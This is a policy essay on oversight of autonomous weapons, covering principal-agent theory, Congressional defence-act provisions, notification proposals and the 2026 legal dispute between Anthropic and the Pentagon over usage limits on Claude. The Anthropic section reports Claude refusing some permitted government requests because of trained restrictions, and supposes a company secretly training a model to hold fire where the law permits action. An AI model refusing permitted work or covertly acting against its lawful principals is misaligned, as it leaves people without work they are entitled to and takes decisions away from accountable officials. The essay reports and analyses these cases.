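Samuel Huntington recommended a different arrangement in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under what he called objective control, politicians set the goals of a war and leave officers alone within their professional sphere, and in return the officers stay out of politics. Feaver thinks civilians have the right to intrude as far as they like, even into tactics, although doing so may be unwise.

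### The case for letting civilians be wrong

Officers can usually judge better than a minister how likely a plan is to fail. But military expertise can't settle how much risk a country should run, or what a victory is worth. Voters gave politicians the authority to decide that and can remove them if they decide badly. An officer who blocks a foolish but lawful order puts his judgment in place of the voters'. Feaver argues that the officer should make his case against the order and then obey it.

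The argument that elected leaders have a right to be wrong depends on voters learning what happened. It also does little to protect foreigners, who may die because of a president's mistake and have no vote. Their protection has to come from the law of war, since a right to be wrong doesn't include a right to order crimes.

The same reasoning lets elected leaders set a weapon's acceptable error rate. Testers can measure the rate, but whether destroying enemy radars justifies it is a political judgment, which a minister can make only if someone tells her the rate.

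### When part of the agent is software

An autonomous munition has no interests of its own, so it has no reason to resist an order as an officer might, by leaking to a newspaper or stalling until the next election. If a president orders a drone fleet to stay on one side of a border, its software may follow the order more exactly than a colonel who thinks it is stupid. Feaver's theory would count this as an improvement, because it treats foot-dragging as shirking even when the officers are right. People who think reluctant officers have sometimes prevented disasters will be less likely to welcome the change.

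Punishment has no effect on software either, so the inequality above no longer describes the agent. Economists call it moral hazard when an agent behaves differently because nobody is watching, and adverse selection when the principal can't tell what kind of agent she is hiring. Civilians worry about both with soldiers, but the main problem with software is closer to adverse selection. The buyers of a seeker that passed its trials in the desert may not know that it will fail in a valley.

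The people who make and buy the software can still shirk. A contractor who wants a sale or a programme manager who wants to meet a deadline might leave bad trial results out of a summary. Civilians therefore have to watch more organisations than before, including companies whose engineers have never sworn an oath or attended a congressional hearing.

Overseeing autonomous weapons takes technical skill. A committee's staff can read a general's order, but they need to know some statistics to understand why a weapon with 98 percent accuracy might still attack mostly civilian objects. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on such matters until Congress closed it in 1995. Congress still has its watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, but many of the other experts it hears from work for the Pentagon or its suppliers.

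Design choices can also escape political notice. Suppose legislators vote money for 500 radar-hunting munitions after hearing that 2 percent of attacks will hit the wrong thing. A year later, units complain that the munitions too often fail to attack real radars. The programme office lowers the confidence score needed for an attack, and the error rate rises to 5 percent. If the army uses all 500, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 10 to 25. Nobody has disobeyed an order. The price and number of munitions have not changed, so a legislator reading the budget would see no difference.

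Huntington's division of labour doesn't help much here, because the person who changed the setting may be neither a politician nor an officer. Feaver's theory is clearer, since it entitles elected leaders to make the decision. They can't approve every setting in every weapon, but they could reserve for themselves the few that trade civilian lives against military effect, and require the Pentagon to report any change beyond an agreed margin.

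### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislatures monitor governments in two main ways. As Malik and colleagues recount, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named them in 1984. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by auditing programmes, visiting bases and questioning officials. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they wait for others, such as journalists, campaign groups or angry constituents, to report problems. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire-alarm oversight, because patrols are expensive and most of what legislators inspect turns out to be in order.

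"Fire alarm" oversight, in which legislators rely on others to report problems, works badly for weapons that are fast and secret. Secrecy rules keep most people away from the weapons' records. The people harmed usually live abroad and have no representative in the legislature, and fewer soldiers are present to report what went wrong. If a hundred drones share a flaw, they can all make the same mistake before the first complaint arrives.

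Some failures still draw legislators' attention, because a destroyed school is hard to hide, but a lowered confidence score isn't visible from outside. Routine inspections therefore work better than waiting for visible failures before a weapon enters service, when legislators can still examine test results and keep it out.

A legislature could require the armed forces by law to notify a committee whenever certain events occur, such as a waiver, a major software change or a strike on the wrong target. Oversight would then depend less on outsiders noticing a problem. But the armed forces would be reporting on themselves, so the committee would also need the power to check whether they had left anything out.

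### Reports that Congress already receives

The United States Congress has begun to require the Pentagon to report to it on autonomous weapons, mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act added a yearly report, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

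Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to report to Congress when it waives the directive's senior review. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the report must identify the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long it will last. Lawfare says the section also lets Congress see the Pentagon's legal analysis.

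This is a useful warning. Officials who have given a dated reason for skipping a review cannot easily revise it after a disaster, and legal analysis would show legislators which facts the lawyers had assumed. If the waiver has a stated duration, a committee can also ask what happened when it expired.

The requirement to report waivers to Congress covers only weapons for which someone sought a waiver. If Pentagon officials decide that a munition is semi-autonomous, it needs no senior review and therefore no waiver. The same applies if a military service decides that a software update isn't a "substantial" change. An official who wants to avoid a report has a reason to favor these classifications. To detect this, Congress would need a list of the exemptions as well as the waivers, with the reasoning for each.

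The same act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. One sets up a steering committee of senior officials to make policy on the most advanced AI, and another requires a standard way of assessing the models the Pentagon uses. Many of the rest are meant to speed up adoption.

### The Senate committee's rules of June 2026

Relations between Congress and the Pentagon were poor by the summer of 2026. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements. Trump had just ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can change by itself because it is a policy, not a law.

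On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The draft would put the directive's review process into law, so that the president or defence secretary could not abolish it without Congress. Arms Control Today reports that the wording largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

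The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The second phrase comes from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that his amendment was meant to keep authority over lethal force with humans. Senator Kelly's office (2026) also lists a study of whether soldiers lose essential skills as they come to rely on AI.

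Neither phrase is precise, but the draft goes on to specify what a weapon must have.

| Requirement in the June draft | What an inspector could check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the weapon and receive adequate monitoring data | What the screen shows during a trial | How many weapons one operator may supervise |
| Operators can intervene or end an attack, with a fail-safe for manual control | Whether the abort button works, and how quickly | What happens once an enemy jams the link |
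| The weapon keeps records of target selection data and logic | Whether investigators can read them after a strike | Who approved the target list |
| The Pentagon keeps a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Whether known incidents appear in it | Whether the units that launch the weapon see the entries |

These features are much easier to check than "appropriate" judgment. But the requirement for manual control could keep a weapon like the Harpy out of service, unless limits set before launch count as intervention, as the Pentagon would presumably argue.

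An incident repository would improve accountability the most, partly because it would include near misses. If a munition dives at a weather radar and misses, no one is killed and the press doesn't cover it, so other units may learn of it only from the repository.

The draft would also forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". That would write into law the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise to keep a human in the loop. The draft would still let AI help to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit this. The difference matters because a president might have only minutes to choose between options that software had prepared.

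Experts who spoke to Small Wars Journal gave the draft qualified support. One of them, Tsotniashvili, called it a step forward but said that writing the directive into law would not by itself make oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial". Davidovic said that the more autonomous a system becomes, the more its developers' decisions determine what happens. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) found that Congress's proposals still left important gaps in protecting civilians.

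Writing the directive into law seems less risky than letting one official remove its safeguards quickly. Congress amends laws slowly, and the directive's definitions leave out targeting software on a headquarters server, so a statute that copied them would make the omission harder to correct. But Congress passes a defence act every year and could fix the wording then.

### The HALO Act and S. 4656

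Several Democrats introduced their own bills at about the same time. Senator Adam Schiff proposed the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June. It would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so officials would gain less by classing a weapon as semi-autonomous.

S. 4656, another bill before the U.S. Congress, uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word and expressly includes weapons that a human supervises. A shared definition would let inspectors use the same categories under the Pentagon's directive and the law, but the arguments over what it means to "select" a target would also apply to both.

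Stand-alone bills like these rarely become law, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027. Their wording can still be used in the annual defence act. Arms Control Today found that the Senate committee's draft had less specific protections against domestic surveillance than the Democrats' other proposals. This suggests that the sponsors gave up more specific protections to get Republican votes.

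### Fewer people to do the testing

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The director's staff oversee realistic trials and report the results to Congress every year. This makes the office one of the legislature's best means of regular oversight, because legislators can learn that a drone swarm failed its trial even though few of them could organise one.

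The June draft would have this office check that autonomous weapons work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. Hegseth had already ordered the office to reduce its staff by about half in May 2025.

Learning systems need far more test cases than simpler equipment such as trucks, so the work would grow as the cuts shrink the staff. Congress would have given an office a job while letting the Pentagon remove the people who could do it. Supporters of the cuts can argue that the services run their own tests and that extra review delays weapons soldiers need, which may be true for the simpler equipment.

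The Senate draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and its commander might become the main authority for testing them. The evidence for the testing role is thin, since it comes from a summary of the bill on the website PolicyRisk. If the summary is right, the officer responsible for getting drones into use would also decide whether they had passed their tests. That would recreate the conflict of interest that led Congress to set up the test office.

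### Two bills in December, and no law

In the House of Representatives, a draft version from the Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents, an update of policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The full House passed its bill on 22 July. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to keep robust safeguards in the final act.

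On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated language. The House produced a different text the same day, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Cole (2026), in *Competing defense bills emerge*, reported the next morning that the two chambers had failed to agree on a compromise. Neither text was law on 9 December. Both chambers must pass the same wording, and the president must then sign it unless Congress overrides a veto.

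The House text contains a section on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Other sections cover a repository of test results, an alternative route for testing some weapons, and autonomy requirements for unmanned ships. It is unconfirmed whether either text retains the June rules on human judgment, intervention and targeting records, the incident repository, or the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons.

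Approval in June is weak evidence that a provision survived. For example, Republicans in both chambers had voted to rename the Department of Defense the Department of War, but negotiators dropped the change from both December texts. Until Congress passes a new act, the reports under earlier acts remain the main legal tools for overseeing autonomous weapons.

### Notice within 72 hours

The American reports on waivers cover weapons and contain little information about particular operations. In October 2026 Malik and colleagues proposed requiring governments to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for an offensive operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive tools would be exempt.

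The notice would confirm that officials had established who was deploying the weapon and who had authorised it, and that they had weighed the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. It would also identify the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects. The government would keep the secret evidence, and the oversight body would eventually publish a censored summary.

A ministry could meet such a requirement with a page of reassurances, so the proposal lets the oversight body question the internal reviewers in closed session. A false summary is easy to write, but several officials will struggle to keep a false story consistent under repeated questioning. The notice would alert the oversight body, as in "fire alarm" oversight, and the questioning would be a brief form of "police patrol" oversight. Malik and colleagues admit they know of no direct test of whether this works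 on secret operations.

They also identify a loophole in their own scheme. If the duty to notify begins only when officials formally find that a commander is responsible for the weapon, they can avoid notifying anyone by never making that finding. The duty should therefore begin with the authorisation.

The larger obstacle is that hardly any legislature could legally receive the notice. Malik and colleagues compared six oversight bodies.

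| Country | Oversight body | Legal access to secrets | Obstacle to receiving the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | It may not examine ongoing operations, and the prime minister must agree that an operation is over |
| United States | House and Senate intelligence committees | Yes | None for covert action, but military cyber operations follow different rules |
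| India | Standing Committee on Defence | No | It cannot compel anyone to brief it |
| Germany | Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Partial, since the government may refuse | It oversees the intelligence services but not the army's cyber forces |
| France | Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | Yes | The law excludes ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Australia | Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, present or proposed |

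Only the American committees could receive it today, and only for covert action. Malik and colleagues explain the pattern as a bargain in which governments opened their secret files to legislators on condition that the legislators did not second-guess operations under way. In several countries, the statute that gives legislators this access also excludes operations from it.

The researchers based the comparison on their own reading of the statutes. As a check, they had three instances of a large language model classify the six bodies separately, and in all three results only the United States clearly qualified. This adds limited support, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The quoted laws are better evidence, and the British, French and Australian exclusions are explicit.

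Canada, which is not one of the six, has a more promising model. A minister there can stop the parliamentary committee on national security from reviewing an ongoing operation if the review would be harmful, but the minister has to give reasons, and the review can go ahead once the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would combine that rule with a duty to notify at the start. Legislators might still have to wait before investigating, but somebody outside the government would hold a dated record in the meantime.

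The paper's historical cases support the proposal less well. The paper argues that notification would have created a chance for accountability over Stuxnet, the sabotage software discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and over NotPetya and Volt Typhoon. Russia launched NotPetya, and the United States attributes Volt Typhoon to China. The paper concedes that no Chinese institution has a comparable mandate, and it is hard to imagine Russia's parliament questioning military intelligence. Only Stuxnet, which the paper attributes to the United States and Israel, tests what a democracy might have done differently.

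### Would the rule work for drones?

The proposal covers only cyber weapons, though physical ones raise the same problem of authorisation that comes before anyone knows the exact target.

American law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, a category that Malik and colleagues say centres on killing or capturing specific individuals. One combined briefing every three months covers military cyber operations. A 72-hour rule would therefore be a big change for cyber weapons, but it would allow more time than present law does for reporting strikes on named people.

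The 48-hour rule may not cover autonomous weapons, however, because it defines the target as a specific individual. A munition that searches a valley for any radar of a certain type isn't aimed at a specific individual, even if it kills two technicians. An autonomous weapon could therefore attract less notice than a sniper, even though people used far less judgment in choosing whom it killed.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Unless Congress authorizes the war, the president must withdraw those forces after 60 days, though this deadline can be extended. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past the deadline. Its lawyers argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced so little danger. Replacing pilots with autonomous aircraft would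 let a president make the same argument about almost any air campaign.

The most obvious difference between cyber operations and drone warfare is volume. Suppose an army launches 300 loitering munitions a day and sends a legislative committee a notice for each. If the committee's staff took half an hour to read each notice, they would need 150 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 19 people. They would soon be approving notices with little scrutiny, as an overloaded targeting officer does with strikes.

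A workable rule for physical weapons would require notice of each decision to use a type of weapon in a given area for a given period. The notice would identify the official who authorised the use, the permitted targets and the error rate that official had accepted. The army could report individual launches later, in bulk, and notify the committee separately if it changed any of those terms. This might be more useful than the cyber version, because legislators would have time to object to an authorisation that runs for three months, while a single strike is usually over well before the 72 hours have passed.

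The six-country comparison is a poor guide to oversight of military force, because most of the bodies it covers oversee intelligence agencies rather than armed forces. The German panel has no authority over the army, but Germany's parliament must approve armed deployments abroad in advance. India's committee oversees the defence ministry but has no right to see secret material. A country that wanted its legislature to be notified of drone operations would need to look first at its defence committee.

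Even a well-drafted version of the proposal would not cover decision-support systems. It applies only to weapons that can act without a human approving each attack, and people chose the target at Minab. A 72-hour rule would therefore not have required anyone to notify Congress of that strike.

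## When the supplier limits how its AI is used

While Congress was still drafting rules for military AI, Anthropic was supplying its AI model, Claude, to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove both limits, and the dispute reached two federal courts.

Unlike a firm that sells artillery shells, a firm that sells AI can keep some control over how customers use its product, though much less than the rhetoric of 2026 suggested.

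### What a supplier can see or stop

A supplier can write limits into a contract. It can also issue a usage policy, which lists uses that customers agree to avoid, and it can give some customers a shorter list. It can train the model to refuse certain requests. It decides how each new version will behave, and it can stop selling altogether.

How much a supplier's limits achieve depends on where the model runs. A company can monitor requests and block users on its own servers, but it can do neither on a military network, judging by the evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model after handing it over. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't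 see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

| Means of control | What it lets the supplier do | What the supplier can't do once the model runs on a military network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Sue or end the contract after a breach | See whether anyone has broken the term |
| Usage policy | Set different rules for different customers | Enforce the rules by technical means |
| Trained refusal | Stop a request without watching the user | Change what the installed model refuses |
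| Control of updates | Decide how the next version behaves | Install it without the military's approval |
| Withdrawal | Withhold new versions and support | Switch off the installed copy |

Officers have most reason to worry about trained refusals. The military agrees to contract terms in advance, but a targeting officer may discover a trained refusal only when the model declines to help during a shift. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, which should catch the obvious refusals, though no test covers every request.

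### Google and Project Maven

The best-known withdrawal came in 2018, when Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage. After thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest and some resigned, the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Other companies took over the work, and the project has since grown into the Maven Smart System.

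In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, Pfaff (2020) warned that ethical objections could deprive the Pentagon of expertise it needed, and urged it to confront these objections early.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

Anthropic had more leverage than Google because the Pentagon already relied on Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud in early March 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*.

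In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

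Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit in his emails to the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The reliability objection would no longer apply if Claude became reliable enough, but the surveillance objection would remain until Congress changed the law. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

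Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law, and warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also complained that its leaders had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions and had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation.

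Michael later said the "approval role" referred to a December meeting. By his account, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to either limit. If accurate, this is the best evidence for the Pentagon's side, because a company executive could have decided by phone whether an operation went ahead. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond the usage limits.

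The complaint about questioning is weaker. It concerned a remark by one unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude. A supplier that can't see how the military uses its model has almost no way to discover a breach except by asking.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The act gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The two threats conflicted, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the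 second that it was essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The "supply chain risk" designation

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers whose products might expose its systems to spying or sabotage. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

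Anthropic replied the same day that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position and that Hegseth had no legal authority over contractors' other business. According to CTV News' *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row*, the United States had never publicly given an American company this designation before.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company would sue, but that the designation covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts.

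### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The first, which Congress passed in 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, from 2018, refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. A federal court in California heard the case under the first law, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case under the second.

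Anthropic won an early order in California on 26 March that suspended the government's measures. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could then use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon.

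On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. By then the government had backed away from the idea that Anthropic had a secret way into deployed models. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with the company. Judge Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public.

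She also found that Hegseth had not given Congress the explanation the 2010 law requires. Before designating a supplier, the defence secretary must tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees identical letters that did not discuss any such measures.

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he had said at the May hearing that it didn't matter whether the court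 considered the current model or the one the military would need three months later, because AI would be "totally different" by then.

Katsas rejected the claim of retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his argument that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic throughout 2024 and 2025 despite the company's advocacy, and acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the designation.

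The two laws' different wording explains part of the disagreement, but the judges also read the same events differently. Katsas's timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, or why Michael's memo listed the company's conduct in the press among the risks. Lin's account is more convincing on those points.

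What Congress meant by the 2018 law is also disputed. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although the legislative history shows that Congress had other threats in mind. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

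On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law stands unless the court overturns it.

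### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier, so any company that signed a new contract presumably accepted "any lawful use". The safeguards these companies negotiated alongside that clause are less clear. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just gained from his company's loss, so his remark is weak evidence about how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

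Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### Is refusing a sale a veto?

The Pentagon's supporters argue that a company should not overrule elected leaders, who have the right to be wrong. Neither the president nor the voters can dismiss Amodei, whereas a president can dismiss a general who obstructs a lawful policy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential software keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure the software will be available.

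Anthropic's defenders reply that a seller who refuses a use doesn't prevent it, because the president can still order an autonomous weapon and buy the software elsewhere. Voters also learned from the refusal that the Pentagon would not rule out either use by contract, a policy it had been negotiating in private for months. Far fewer people would have known if Anthropic had signed. But the refusal did not show that the Pentagon planned either use, and officials may have wanted only to keep their options open.

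Whether a refusal amounts to a veto depends mostly on when the supplier refuses and what alternatives the government has. If a supplier refuses before signing a contract and several others are available, the government loses some time and perhaps some quality. If the only supplier on a classified network withdraws during a war, commanders may have to abandon an operation that elected leaders approved. Anthropic's offer of an orderly handover addresses much of this concern, but a requirement to phone the company for exceptions would raise it again.

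Getto (2026) argues in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* that the law, rather than the Pentagon or Silicon Valley, should set the limits. But somebody has to decide what to do until legislators act.

### When the law is silent

Suppose the Pentagon wants a model to combine phone location records from commercial data brokers and work out which Americans attended a series of protests. Suppose also that Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden this. An "any lawful use" clause would permit it, because whatever the law doesn't forbid counts as lawful.

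When a supplier refuses to allow a use of its AI, it blocks a decision made by an official rather than by legislators. That decision has some authority because the president was elected. But an elected government's right to make mistakes depends on voters being able to judge the results, and they can't judge a secret programme. An open refusal gives Congress a reason to settle the matter, so the supplier has the better argument in this case.

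A supplier's refusal to allow certain uses of its AI may not protect anyone for long, since the Pentagon can hire a less scrupulous company. The refusal also does little good if the supplier keeps its reasons private, because legislators then learn nothing from it.

There is almost as little law on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 by itself, so a contract that allows any lawful use lets it loosen some of the limits on its own use of the AI after the sale.

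### When Congress has decided

Suppose Congress holds public hearings and passes a law allowing autonomous weapons to defend warships against missiles, with set testing standards and a named officer responsible for each ship. A supplier may still decline, as a pacifist may decline a job in an arms factory. But it can no longer say its limits fill a gap left by legislators, and the argument about the right to be wrong favours the government.

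Selling the software and then undermining the law would be much worse. If the company secretly trained the model to hold fire in cases the law covers, sailors could die because of a decision that no elected official made or knew about. The company should state its limits before the navy signs the contract, and the navy should test the model for any undisclosed ones.

Congress could also compel a reluctant company to supply the software. That might be justified if no one else could supply it, but a legal order can't make a model reliable. If the company has warned that its model misidentifies aircraft, officials who overrule the warning should have to record why.

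If Congress instead bans a use, a supplier's matching limit doesn't restrict the Pentagon any further, because "all lawful uses" would already exclude that use. The limit might still help, since it gives the company grounds to end the contract if it learns of a violation.

### The trade-off between expertise and control

A government often has to give up some control over experts to get the best ones. Political scientists call this the competence-control trade-off. Kruck and Johansen (2025), in *The Competence-Control Tradeoff in Military AI Innovation*, apply it to autonomous weapons and examine how states have shifted between ways of controlling private experts.

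In principal-agent theory, dismissal is supposed to make an agent obey. The trade-off here adds that the principal loses a great deal by dismissing an agent if few others can do the work. In February Hegseth chose control and gave up a model whose abilities he had praised three days earlier.

The government didn't stick to that choice for long. In April Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. News reports that month said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Government lawyers were still defending the designation in court at the time.

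## Scrutiny by the press, campaigners, courts and the public

The public learned which contract terms the Pentagon wanted because Anthropic refused them openly. Outsiders usually start with much less information, often only a report that people have died. To hold an army to account for a strike, they have to learn of it, verify what happened, obtain the army's records, find out who made which decision, and force that person or the government to answer. Autonomous weapons make most of these steps harder.

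### From a rumour to an answer

American soldiers killed the villagers of My Lai in March 1968, but the public didn't hear of it until November 1969. Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who had not been there, heard about the killings from men who had, and wrote to members of Congress. The journalist Seymour Hersh later tracked down Lieutenant Calley and published the story. The account of the Lavender system in Gaza also came from insiders.

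The crew of a loitering munition may know only that they launched it and lost contact, so a crew member who wanted to speak out would have little to tell. People near the strike can still film it and speak to reporters, but they don't know why the weapon attacked them.

To verify a strike, reporters and groups such as Airwars compare video, satellite images, interviews and wreckage. Wreckage often shows which weapon was used, but seldom whether a pilot was steering it, because many drones can attack with or without one. This is partly why analysts still disagree about whether the Kargu-2 drones in Libya, described in a 2021 UN report, attacked without a pilot.

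Obtaining records can take years. The New York Times requested the US military's assessments of civilian harm in Iraq and Syria in 2017, sued for them and published them in December 2021. American freedom-of-information law exempts classified material and companies' trade secrets, and targeting software can qualify as both. To investigate a strike, a reporter who obtained the software would also need its settings on that day and the sensor data it received.

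Outsiders also find it hard to know which decision to ask about. Reporters know to ask who gave the order, but not who changed a confidence threshold they have never heard of. The army could truthfully name the officer who launched the weapon without mentioning the threshold.

Outsiders can't compel an answer by themselves, but they can embarrass a government, vote against it, persuade a legislature to use its powers, or sue. Press reports helped force the Pentagon to admit its mistake in Kabul, but they have not forced it to release its report on the school at Minab.

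Stored logs could make outside scrutiny easier than it was at My Lai, where officers could leave things out of their reports. An army could let outsiders check whether its logs had been changed, without publishing the logs themselves. At the end of each day it would run the logs through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters and produces a different string if the file changes. It would publish only the string, which reveals practically nothing about the contents. If a judge or a legislative committee later obtained the logs, an expert could repeat the calculation and compare the results.

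A match would prove that nobody had edited the logs since that day, but not that they were complete to begin with. A munition that loses its communications link may leave no log to check.

### The argument about war without casualties

Outside scrutiny also requires an attentive public. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that citizens whose consent was needed for a war would hesitate, because they would have to fight in it, pay for it and repair the damage. Critics of autonomous weapons worry that voters who no longer bear those burdens will stop hesitating.

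The political scientist John Mueller measured part of this effect in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973). In the Korean and Vietnam wars, American support fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. If support is *S* percent at 100 casualties, then at *C* casualties it is roughly:

*S* − 15 × log₁₀(*C* / 100)

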